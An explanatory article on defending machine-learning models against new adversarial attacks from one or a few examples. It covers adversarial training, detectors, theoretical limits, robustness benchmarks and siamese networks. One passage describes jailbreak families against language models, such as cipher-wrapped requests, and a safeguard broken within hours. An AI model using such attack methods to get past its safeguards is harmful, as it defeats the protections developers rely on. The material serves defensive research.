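# Learning a defence against new adversarial attacks from one or a few examples

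## What does it mean to learn a defence from one adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, usually by a change that people barely notice. In a common illustration, still used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a classifier correctly identifies a picture of a panda. An attacker then shifts the pixel values slightly, and the classifier gives a different answer, although the two pictures look identical to a person. Researchers knew of such attacks on spam filters by 2004. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in deep image networks. They also found that a change made to fool one network can fool another trained on different pictures.

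Most defences learn from large numbers of attacked inputs, and they often fail against kinds of attack missing from those examples. With a one-shot or few-shot defence, the defender adapts the model to a new kind of attack using only one or a few examples of it. Researchers have tried this with image classifiers, detectors that only flag suspicious inputs, and the safeguards around language models.

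### How a small change flips a decision

Suppose a model tells handwritten 7s from 3s by multiplying each of 1,000 pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. It classifies a picture as a 7 if the sum is above zero and as a 3 otherwise. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a picture of a 7 scores +3. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.05. The attacker subtracts 0.05 from every pixel with a positive weight and adds 0.05 to every pixel with a negative one (ignoring pixels already at the end of the scale). Each change lowers the score by only 0.005, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 5, to −2, and the model classifies the picture as a 3. Random noise of the same size would typically have moved the score by only about 0.16, because most of the changes would have cancelled out.

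The example follows an argument by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If w is the list of weights, x the original input and η the change, the new score is w·x + w·η. With n pixels, weights of average size m and a limit of ε per pixel, the attacker can shift the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though the limit per pixel stays the same. On real 3s and 7s, an attack with a limit of 0.25 raised a simple linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks have no single list of weights, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and took one step along its signs. This "fast gradient sign method" changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, with a step of 0.007 per pixel.

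The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. In the definition that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give, an input x′ is an adversarial example for x if the distance between the two is at most ε and the model misclassifies x′. The distance is usually one of three norms:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. In the example above it is 0.05.
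- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line length of the whole change, here about 1.6.
- ℓ0 is the number of pixels changed, here 1,000.

The choice of norm matters because a defence that holds under one norm may fail under another. In the example, an attacker with an ℓ0 budget of 10 could change ten pixels completely, but this would move the score by at most 1, and the classifier would still label the image a 7.

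Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are a poor match for many real attackers. Someone who disguises malware needs the program to keep working, and does not care how many bytes have changed. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among the cases a commercial phishing-page detector was uncertain about. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than computing optimal perturbations.

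### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it inputs and see its outputs. A grey-box attacker knows something in between, such as the network's architecture but not its parameters. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that papers use the same term for different assumptions, so a reader has to check what a given "grey-box" attacker knows.

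What the attacker knows about the defence matters most here. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat, and Carlini and colleagues consider it the only test that matters much. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. Some of the few-shot literature doesn't meet that standard. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023), which updates a classifier each time a new attack appears, assumes a grey-box attacker who has access to the classifier's architecture and training data but no knowledge of the defence.

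### Adversarial training

The usual defence, and the one against which researchers measure the few-shot methods, is adversarial training: the developer trains the model on adversarial examples of its own training data, with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

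In this formula, x is an image, y is its correct label and θ is the model's parameters. L is the loss, which is large when the model does badly on the input. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the change δ in the permitted set S that makes the loss largest. 𝔼 is the average of this worst-case loss over the data 𝒟. The outer minimum represents the defender, who chooses the parameters that make that average as small as possible.

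Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it. For each batch, an attack called projected gradient descent changes the images in several small steps that raise the loss. After each step, it moves any image that has left the permitted set back inside. The developer then updates the parameters on the attacked images and repeats the process with the next batch. Mądry and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack. Against the strongest attacks they tried, it was more than 89% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

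Any protection the formula gives covers only the changes in S. If S contains changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, a low loss doesn't show whether the model can resist an attack that rotates the picture or pastes a sticker on it. Such an attack is novel for that model because the defence had no examples of its type when it was first trained. The developer could enlarge S and train again, but NIST notes that generating attacks throughout training takes a lot of computation and that the finished model is usually less accurate on clean data.

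### Learning a category from a handful of examples

Few-shot learning means learning a new category from a handful of labelled examples, and one-shot learning means learning it from one. The classes the learner has to tell apart are called "ways", and the labelled examples it gets of each class are called "shots". A five-way one-shot task might supply one picture of each of five unfamiliar animals. The learner adapts to these five pictures, called the support set, and is then scored only on how well it sorts further pictures of the same animals, called the query set.

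Only the examples of the new categories count as shots. The learner has normally already trained on a lot of other data, often through many small practice tasks with the same structure, which is called meta-learning. It can carry over an embedding from that training, which is a list of numbers that a network uses to represent an input. *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (2018) describes the aim as placing inputs of one class close together and inputs of different classes far apart.

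Given a good embedding, a simple rule can classify well. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) averages the embeddings of each class's support examples into a prototype. It then gives each class a probability that falls as the query's distance from that class's prototype grows. If a query lies at distance 1 from one prototype and 3 from the only other, the usual exponential weighting gives the nearer class a probability of 88%. With one shot, the single example is the prototype, so an atypical example misplaces the prototype for the whole class.

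### One example of what?

To apply this to attacks, a researcher has to decide what the classes are, and that decision determines what "one example per class" means.

Wang and colleagues keep the original classifier's classes and give the defender K adversarial images for each class, with the correct labels. One shot would mean ten attacked images on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and a hundred on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs with a hundred classes.

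*MetaAdvDet* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to frame the detection of new attacks as a few-shot problem. It uses only two classes, real and adversarial, and each task covers one type of attack. One shot therefore means one attacked image, whatever it depicts, and one clean image.

For language models, the defence is against a family of jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse, and a family is a strategy for writing such prompts, for instance putting a harmful request into a cipher. In *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), the defender sees as few as one successful prompt from each of six strategies. "One" refers only to these observed attacks. The safeguard trains on many more prompts, because another language model first writes about a thousand imitations per strategy.

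The software library *LittleAdversary*, which Harry Collins released for research on one-shot defences, includes models whose training data contain only one adversarial example in total. A defender who needs one example has far less to collect than one who needs a hundred labelled images, so readers need to know how many examples each paper used before comparing one-shot scores.

Two related uses of "few-shot" and "one-shot" cause confusion. Work on "robust few-shot learning" usually concerns a shortage of ordinary training images, rather than of examples of a new attack. *Defensive Few-shot Learning* (2019) deals with classifiers trained on a handful of images for each kind of object, which are especially easy to attack. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* likewise aims at networks that learn new objects from a few pictures and also resist attack. In work on continual defence, Wang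 and colleagues use "one-shot" for a defence that its developers train in a single stage and then freeze, even if that stage uses many thousands of attacked images. By this usage, ordinary adversarial training is one-shot, and their own method, which adapts from a few examples at a time, is the alternative.

### Detecting an attack and classifying it correctly

A defence may try to give the altered panda its correct label, or it may only try to detect that someone has tampered with the picture, in which case it is called a detector. A detector is often enough for a website that screens uploads, since the site can reject the picture, but a car that reads road signs must still identify the sign. The distinction hardly matters for jailbreaks, because the right response to a disguised harmful request is to refuse it, and detecting the request is enough to do that.

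*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detecting worst-case attacks is only slightly easier than classifying them correctly. A classifier is robust on an image at distance ε if it correctly labels every input within ε of that image. Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that can also answer "reject". A detector is robust at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε. The condition on the clean image rules out a detector that rejects every input.

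One can build a classifier that is robust at ε/2 from any detector that is robust at ε. Suppose an attacker has moved an input by at most ε/2. If the detector labels the input, the classifier uses that label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of the attacked input for a point that the detector accepts, and uses that point's label. The search always succeeds because the clean image lies in that region and the detector accepts it. The label is always right because every point in the region is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean image, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε.

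The search is far too slow for a real network, so the construction doesn't produce a usable classifier, but it can be used to check published claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier in 2021 trained without extra data reached about 79% at that smaller budget. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known.

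The construction needs no extra training data, so it applies directly to few-shot defence. If a detector could learn from one example to withstand every perturbation within ε, then a classifier could learn from the same example to withstand every perturbation within ε/2, given unlimited computing time. That would be astonishing, and a high score from a few-shot detector is usually evidence of something much weaker. Ma and colleagues, for instance, built their benchmark from images generated by fifteen attack algorithms. Recognising a particular algorithm's output is useful, but it doesn't show how the detector would fare on all the other inputs within ε.

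### Why defenders would want to start from so few

If a researcher publishes an attack with its code, the defender can run the code to produce as many training examples as needed. Ma and colleagues considered the case where an attack appears without its code and the defender has only the examples that somebody has caught. They thought new attacks arrive too quickly for anyone to gather the tens of thousands of examples that most detectors then needed. Network security has a similar problem. *Leveraging Siamese Networks for One-Shot Intrusion Detection Model* (2020) simulates it by leaving one class of cyber-attack out of training and testing whether its Siamese network can recognise that class from a few labelled samples without retraining.

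Waiting for more data also does harm. Wang and colleagues point out that the defender's collection grows as attacks on the model succeed, so by the time the training set is large enough, the model has already been attacked successfully many times. Peng and colleagues add that the alternative, a fixed defence strong enough to stop every attack, has a poor record. Representation rerouting, one of the better safeguards for language models, was publicly broken within hours of its release. Peng and colleagues propose to watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each family once an instance of it has been found.

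Learning from one example requires somebody to notice the first attack. Peng and colleagues assume that reviewing the model's answers after users have received them can identify successful jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues rely on web crawlers, security staff and users to supply attacked images, and somebody must also label them correctly. An attack subtle enough to go unnoticed would leave the defender with no example to learn from.

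## Why might one example be enough, and why might it not?

A defender who has the first example of a new attack can try to learn how to recognise other inputs that the same method produced, or how to withstand every change an attacker could make within the perturbation budget. One example might well be enough for recognition, but there are strong reasons to doubt that it is enough for resistance. A simple mathematical model shows where the difficulty comes from.

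### An attack method may leave a trace

Adversarial examples are usually generated by an algorithm that changes every input in much the same way. The fast gradient sign method shifts nearly every pixel up or down by exactly ε, whatever the image shows, which ordinary camera noise doesn't do. An attack that pastes on a sticker leaves a patch with sharp edges. Jailbreaks written with one strategy often share a template. If all of a method's outputs share a feature like these, the defender only has to learn to recognise that feature.

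But one example contains much besides the trace. An attacked photograph of a dog differs from a clean photograph of a cat in subject, lighting, background and tampering, and a learner that starts from nothing can't tell which difference matters. Earlier training on other attacks largely solves this problem if it has produced an embedding that reflects tampering and ignores subject matter. The new example then only has to mark a position in that space, and further inputs from the same attack should land nearby. Some attacked images already separate from clean ones in the embeddings of networks trained on ordinary pictures.

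One example can be enough only if the embedding captures what distinguishes the new attack. An embedding trained only on pixel noise may map a slightly rotated picture to the same point as the original, and then no number of examples will help. The example also has to be typical of the attack method that produced it.

### A defence has to hold everywhere in a region

A robust model has to classify every point within ε of an image correctly. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so even if an attacker could only move each value up or down by the full ε, there would be 2^3,072 possible perturbations, a number with 925 digits. A caught example shows the defender just one of them. A defence that handles all but a tiny fraction of these points still fails if the attacker can find that fraction, and gradient-based attacks are efficient at finding it.

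The attack also changes when the defence does, because updating the model changes its gradient and the fast gradient sign method then produces a different perturbation. Some features of the old perturbation will remain, such as the equal size of all the changes, but others were specific to the old model, and a learner with one example has no obvious way to tell them apart.

### One clean example in 10,000 dimensions

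Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a model simple enough to work out by hand. There are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and each input is a list of d numbers. Inputs in the first class are centred at some list θ and those in the second at −θ, with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each coordinate. The learner isn't given θ. It multiplies each of n labelled examples by its label, so that they all scatter around θ, and averages the results to get a list of weights w. It then classifies a new input x by the sign of the score w·x.

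Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, each coordinate of the centre has size 1, and the noise is 5. A single coordinate is then almost useless for classification, because the noise is five times as large as the signal. With one training example, each weight is also a signal of size 1 plus noise of 5.

The signal adds 1 × 1 per coordinate to the score of a new input from the first class, or 10,000 in total. The noise in the weights is independent of the noise in the new input, so noise adds zero to the score on average but spreads the scores out. The squared length of w is about 10,000 × (1 + 25) = 260,000, so its length is about 510 and the standard deviation of the score is about 5 × 510 = 2,550. The average score is therefore almost four standard deviations above zero, and the classifier gets only about one input in 20,000 wrong.

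As with the handwritten 7, an attacker who can change each coordinate by ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A normal variable with mean 1 and standard deviation 5 has an average absolute value of 4.07, so the sum is about 40,700. The attacker wipes out the whole average margin when

$$\varepsilon = \frac{10{,}000}{40{,}700} \approx 0.25 .$$

At that point half of all inputs fail, although the change to each coordinate is only a twentieth of the noise already in it. Averaging 25 examples divides the noise in the weights by √25, which reduces it to 1. The average absolute weight falls to 1.17 and the sum falls to about 11,700, so the attacker must change each coordinate by 10,000 / 11,700 ≈ 0.86.

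| | 1 example | 25 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in each weight | 5 | 1 |
| Average absolute weight | 4.07 | 1.17 |
| Error on clean inputs | about 0.005% | practically zero |
| Change per coordinate at which 1% of inputs fail | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Change per coordinate at which half of inputs fail | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The limit is 1, because a change of that size can move both class centres to zero. The 25 examples bring the classifier most of the way to that limit, but they hardly improve its ordinary accuracy, which was already close to perfect. The noise in the weights cancels on clean inputs, but an attacker who knows the weights can push every coordinate against its weight, noise included, so that the effects add up.

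Schmidt and colleagues proved general versions of both halves of this. If θ has length √d and the noise is at most a constant times d^(1/4), then with high probability one example gives a classifier with at most 1% ordinary error. For robust error of at most 1%, one example is still enough when ε is no more than a quarter of d^(−1/4). For larger ε, up to a quarter, it is enough to average a constant times ε²√d examples. The lower bound covers every possible learning method. With θ drawn at random and noise of a constant times d^(1/4), the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2 whenever

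$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} .$$

So for a fixed ε, the number of examples a learner needs grows roughly as the square root of the dimension. A classifier with an error of one half is no better than one that gives every input the same label.

To prove the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues give the attacker the same examples as the learner. The attacker uses them to make the best available estimate of the class centre, then subtracts that estimate from inputs of the first class and adds it to inputs of the second. To anyone who has only those examples, both classes now appear to scatter around zero in the same way, so no classifier learned from them can separate the classes. The attack fits within the budget if no coordinate of the estimate exceeds ε. With few examples, the best estimate stays close to zero, so a small budget is enough.

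The figure of 0.25 applies to the averaging classifier, and another learner might do better with the same example. Noise of 5 is also outside the range covered by the explicit constants in the proofs, so the figures above come from a direct calculation. The exact form of the lower bound still applies, and it implies that every learner has an expected robust error of at least 47% at ε = 0.9, given one example, noise of 5 and a randomly drawn centre in 10,000 dimensions. Someone who knew the centre exactly could still classify almost perfectly under that attack.

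### What changes when the example is an attacked one

All the training examples in this model are clean. A few-shot defender has an attacked example, which provides a different kind of information. Extending the worked example shows how useful that information is.

The attacker facing the one-example classifier subtracts the same pattern from every input of the first class. Each coordinate of the pattern has size 0.25 and the sign of the corresponding weight. If the defender has one attacked input and its clean original, subtracting the attacked input from the original gives the exact pattern. The defender can then remove that direction from the weights, so that adding or subtracting the pattern at any strength no longer affects the score. One example is therefore enough to defeat this attack completely, but the defence makes the classifier less accurate on clean inputs. The average margin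 falls from 10,000 to about 3,550 and the standard deviation of the score falls to about 1,540, so the error on clean inputs rises to about 1%.

The attacker can now compute a new pattern for the repaired classifier. The repaired classifier's absolute weights sum to about 24,600, so the new pattern reduces the margin to zero at 3,550 / 24,600 ≈ 0.14 per coordinate, compared with 0.25 for the original classifier. The repaired classifier is therefore easier to attack, even though the defender learned the first attack's trace perfectly.

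The defender in this example also had the advantage of seeing the clean original. Without it, nobody could identify a pattern of size 0.25 amid noise of size 5 from the attacked input alone. Real attacks are harder in one respect, because most compute a different perturbation for each image, and the learner has to find what those perturbations have in common.

Schmidt and colleagues point out that their lower bound applies to methods that must work for most possible class centres, so a learner with some prior knowledge of the right centre could need fewer examples. Such knowledge helps a great deal in their second model, where every coordinate is either +1 or −1 and random noise flips some of them. Resetting each incoming value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single clean example is then enough for robust error of at most 1%. A similar thresholding step sharply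 reduced the data that networks needed to become robust on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white. It made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

Practice on earlier attacks also gives a model prior knowledge. Whether it helps with a new attack depends on how much that attack has in common with the earlier ones. Researchers have measured this by testing models on attacks the models had seen no examples of.

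### How much a detector recognises without any examples

The baseline for a few-shot defence is the model's performance with no examples. If a model already handles a new attack, a good score after seeing one example of it is little evidence that the example helped.

For detectors, the baseline can be extremely high. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained a detector on one attack at a time and tested it on seven others. After training only on the fast gradient sign method, the detector reached an average macro-F1 of 99.25% on other gradient-based attacks. (Macro-F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one score for each class, then averages the two scores.) This is good evidence that attacks share a common trace, but most of the attacks in the test are closely related. Several repeat the gradient-sign step, or add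 momentum or a random start to it.

The same detector scored 84.39% on TIPIM, which the paper treats as a physical rather than a digital perturbation. Training instead on BIM, which repeats the gradient-sign step, raised the TIPIM score to 89.02%, and training on TIFGSM, a variant designed to survive small shifts of the image, raised it to 98.12%. A one-shot detector tested on another gradient-sign variant has almost no room to improve, so the test can barely show whether its one example helped. The 84.39% score on TIPIM leaves about fifteen points of room for improvement.

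### How far robust training carries over

Training a classifier against one type of attack may not protect it against others. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on photographs from 100 classes against five types of attack: pixel changes limited by the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm, changes to the coefficients of JPEG compression, and elastic deformation, which bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber. They tested every network against 32 attacks of these types at different strengths. Robustness to elastic deformation carried over poorly to the other types, and training against stronger deformations generally raised accuracy on such deformations but lowered it on all the other types. ℓ2 training did slightly worse than ℓ∞ training against ℓ∞ attacks but better against all the others.

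Some of these conflicts may be unavoidable. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proved a trade-off in a simple model where one pixel is a strong clue to the class and many others are weak clues. A classifier that relies on the strong pixel resists small ℓ∞ noise, but an attacker who shifts the picture can hide that pixel among the others. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, the strong pixel has 49 possible positions. A classifier can ignore all 49 and use the weak clues elsewhere, but small ℓ∞ noise can reverse those clues. In this setting, learning to resist shifts means giving up resistance to ℓ∞ noise, however many examples the defender has.

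*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports the same mixture of help and harm. Training against Gabor noise, a striped texture laid over the picture, also improved robustness to norm-bounded attacks and elastic deformation, and training against ℓ1 attacks helped with several other types. Training against JPEG-based attacks reduced robustness to other attacks the most, and training against a wood-grain texture also reduced it widely. A defender who adapts to a single new attack therefore needs to recheck robustness to the old ones.

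Transfer between attacks can also fail completely. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compared two attacks on malware detectors. One is projected gradient descent, which makes small changes to every pixel of an image made from the program. The other, MalGuise, alters the program itself in a few places and keeps its structure intact. Training against MalGuise gave no robustness to projected gradient descent, and training against projected gradient descent gave no consistent robustness to MalGuise. A larger training budget didn't reliably help.

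Even a change in the strength of one attack can be a problem. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) studies the case where the defender doesn't know the attacker's budget. Its network takes an assumed budget as an extra input, and it transferred better than ordinary adversarial training when the assumption was wrong. This flexibility is useful, but the attacks differ only in strength.

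### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

A model's accuracy under a new attack is hard to interpret on its own, because some attacks are stronger than others. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) express this accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training on the same attack. A score of 100 means the model does as well as one trained on that attack. They average the scores over six attacks that they ask developers never to train on, including simulated fog and snow that an algorithm adjusts to cause errors.

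An undefended network scored 14.0, the best network with ℓ∞ training 42.3, and the best with ℓ2 training 50.7. Training on both norms reached 50.9 but took twice the computation of ℓ2 training. Networks trained directly on one of the attacks scored above 80 on it, and often above 90. Adversarial training therefore closed roughly half the gap without training on the attacks themselves, leaving the other half for a few-shot defence to close.

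More training against the familiar attack eventually weakened the defence against unforeseen ones. When Kang and colleagues raised the ℓ∞ training budget from 4 to 16 (on a scale where pixel values run to 255), the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the score against unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image alterations and uses no attacks, raised a standard network's unforeseen score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its clean accuracy.

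The largest of these comparisons, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), tested 706 robust models on six attacks absent from their training: a larger budget in the same norm, a different norm, a recolouring attack, a warping attack and two attacks based on perceived similarity. Average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 18 percentage points for models trained against ℓ∞ attacks and by 42 points for those trained against ℓ2 attacks. On ImageNet it fell by 22 points. The CIFAR-10 model that did best on the familiar attack dropped from 70.7% to 35.8%. Some of the decline reflects the new attacks' strength rather than their novelty, since the scores have no correction like the one Kang and colleagues used.

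Success against the familiar attack was a poor predictor of success against attacks outside the norms. HE, a method that normalises a network's embeddings to lie on a sphere, ranked 70th on the familiar attack with 53.8%, but it scored 46.2% on the unforeseen ones, over ten points more than the method that ranked first on the familiar attack. Most of the other remedies that Li and colleagues examined, including extra data and larger models, had limited or no benefit.

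A defence can have a good average score and still fail completely against some attacks. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defences on CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. They also scored each defence's accuracy relative to that of a network trained on the attack in question. The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was 3.30, so every defence faced at least one attack where it kept no more than about a thirtieth of the accuracy that specialised training would have given. In the worst case, all 16 did worse than random guessing. An attacker who can choose among the 180 attacks will use the most damaging one, so a few-shot defence that raises the average by a few points may leave that attacker's success rate unchanged.

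### Training on perceived similarity

A defender might prepare for unforeseen attacks by training against a range of image changes broad enough to include most of them. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposed doing this with LPIPS, a distance that compares two images by how differently they activate the layers of a neural network. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel norms do. In perceptual adversarial training, the attacker may make any change that stays within a set LPIPS distance of the original image, which includes many small warps and colour shifts as well as pixel noise.

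In the comparison by Dai and colleagues, this method had the second-best worst-case score, 3.04, and a close relative had the best, 3.30, but both scores are so low that every defence failed. The perceptually trained network was also much less accurate on clean images, classifying 71.58% correctly, against 88.87% for the defence with the best average score. Warping attacks remained especially hard, and no defence scored higher than 38.48 on elastic deformation.

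### The nearest-neighbour comparison

The oldest one-example rule in machine learning gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, compared this rule with adversarial training, measuring distance between raw pixel values. The rule needs no attacked examples to be robust to small changes. Suppose the nearest example of the right class is at distance D and the nearest example of any other class is at distance D + δ. If an attacker moves the input by less than δ/2 in any direction, the first distance stays below D + δ/2 and the second stays above it, so the label doesn't change.

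Hagai and Weiss compared the nearest-neighbour rule with 69 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. All the models had been trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, some of them with millions of extra images. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1.74, the nearest-neighbour rule was more robust than almost all of them. In more detailed tests on 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs and frogs, they compared the rule with TRADES, a strong form of adversarial training, with settings tuned separately for each pair.

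| Accuracy on 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes | Clean | ℓ∞ attack (8/255) | ℓ2 attack (1.74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 75% | 59% | 53% |
| TRADES, trained on ℓ∞ | 93% | 73% | 28% |
| TRADES, trained on both | 94% | 73% | 29% |
| Always the same answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last row follows from the two classes being equally common and is not from Hagai and Weiss. A classifier that ignores its input is right half the time under any attack, so the nearest-neighbour rule's 53% is only slightly better. The rule did much better on pairs of handwritten digits, where its accuracy under the ℓ2 attack was 85%, compared with less than 1% for TRADES. Under the attack that TRADES was trained against, TRADES scored 97% and the rule scored 79%.

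The ℓ2 attack is considerably stronger than the one used in training, though Hagai and Weiss describe it as only slightly different. Its budget of 1.74 is the ℓ2 length of a change that moves every value by the full 8/255, so the ℓ2 attacker can do everything the ℓ∞ attacker can and more, such as turning one pixel from black to white. RobustBench's own ℓ2 ranking uses a budget of 0.5. The models' failure therefore reflects both a new kind of change and a larger budget. The TRADES version trained on both attacks hardly improved against the ℓ2 attack.

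Hagai and Weiss don't recommend comparing raw pixels in practice, because accuracy on clean inputs is too low. They suggest finding nearest neighbours in a better feature space, which is close to what a few-shot learner does with its embedding. The guarantee then applies to distances in the embedding. If a small change to the pixels can move an input a long way in that space, an attacker can use it to get the input misclassified, and the nearest-neighbour rule is no longer robust.

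## How does a siamese network learn a defence from a single adversarial example?

A siamese network takes two inputs and estimates whether they belong to the same class. Researchers first built such networks in the 1990s to match handwritten signatures. A bank may have only one specimen of a customer's signature, which is far too little to train a classifier but enough to compare with the signature on a cheque. Similarly, a defence against a new attack can compare inputs with the first adversarial example that somebody catches.

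The defender can add the adversarial example to the training data, where it forms a pair with every clean image. Alternatively, the defender can leave a trained network unchanged and store the example as a reference to compare new inputs with.

### How two inputs become one score

The two copies in a siamese network are really one network, f, run twice with the same weights. An input therefore gets the same embedding whichever side it enters on. In the version that Kulkarni (2018), in *Siamese networks for generating adversarial examples*, describes, the network subtracts one embedding from the other, number by number, and ignores the signs. A sigmoid function then turns a weighted sum of these differences into a score between 0 and 1:

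$$p(x_1,x_2)=\sigma\Big(b-\sum_j w_j\,\big|f_j(x_1)-f_j(x_2)\big|\Big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here f_j(x) is the j-th number in the embedding of x. Training adjusts b and the weights w_j along with the network itself. A score of 0.5 or more means "same class".

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, both weights are 5 and b is 4. Two clean photographs with embeddings (0.9, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3) differ by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so their score is σ(4 − 1.5) = 0.92. An attacked photograph at (0.2, 0.8) differs from the first clean one by 1.3, so the score for that pair is σ(4 − 6.5) = 0.08.

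Each training pair has a label y, which is 1 if the two inputs belong together and 0 if they don't. The loss for the pair is

$$L=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

If the clean pair has the label "same" and the second pair has the label "different", both scores are nearly right and each pair has a loss of 0.08. If the network had given the second pair a score of 0.92, the loss would have been 2.58, and training would have changed the weights to push the two embeddings apart.

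*Leveraging Siamese Networks for One-Shot Intrusion Detection Model*, the study of network attacks mentioned earlier, uses a different loss, called the contrastive loss. It works directly with the straight-line distance d between the two embeddings:

$$L=y\,d^2+(1-y)\,\max(m-d,\,0)^2$$

The loss pulls pairs from the same class together and pushes pairs from different classes apart, but only until they are a distance m, called the margin, from each other. With a margin of 1, a pair from different classes has a loss of 0.36 at distance 0.4 and a loss of zero at distance 1.2. Without this cut-off, a few pairs that are already very far apart could dominate the training.

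### How much a thousand pairs are worth

Suppose a defender has one attacked photograph of a dog and 1,000 clean photographs, 100 from each of ten classes. The attacked photograph forms 1,000 pairs with the clean ones, and the clean ones form another 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs among themselves. The defender labels each pair "same" or "different", depending on the purpose of the defence. For a detector, the classes are "clean" and "attacked", so all 1,000 pairs that include the attacked photograph are "different". For a classifier that should still recognise the dog, the 100 pairs that match the attacked photograph with a clean dog are labelled "same", and its other 900 pairs are "different".

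A thousand pairs may look like plenty of evidence, but they all contain the same attacked photograph. If it's untypical of the attack, all 1,000 pairs are misleading in the same way. Suppose the defender wants to know how far attacked images typically lie from clean ones in the embedding. Each measured distance depends partly on which attacked image is in the pair and partly on which clean one. If these two influences are independent and each adds a variance of 1, the average over n pairs that share an attacked image has a variance of 1 + 1/n. The average over N pairs with no images in common has a variance of 2/N. The two are equal when

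$$N=\frac{2n}{n+1}.$$

| Clean images paired with the one attacked image | Pairs among the clean images | Unrelated pairs that would be equally informative |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1.998 |

Pairs made from one attacked image are always worth less than two unrelated pairs, however many clean images the defender adds. Ten attacked images, each paired with 100 clean ones, make 1,000 pairs, but these are worth about 18 unrelated pairs.

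Pairing doesn't give the attacked photograph any extra weight in training either. Each of the 1,001 photographs, clean or attacked, appears in 1,000 of the 500,500 pairs, so the attacked one counts no more than any other. The defender can select its pairs more often, but could just as well repeat the photograph in ordinary training.

A detector has a further problem, because a single attacked image has no other attacked image to form a "same" pair with. Pairing it with itself teaches the network nothing, since the distance is always zero. The network can therefore satisfy all 1,000 pairs by memorising this dog and moving its embedding away from everything else. With the contrastive loss, these pairs stop affecting the weights once the dog's embedding is beyond the margin, even if every other image from the same attack still lies among the clean ones. Two attacked images would give one useful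 "same" pair, and five would give ten.

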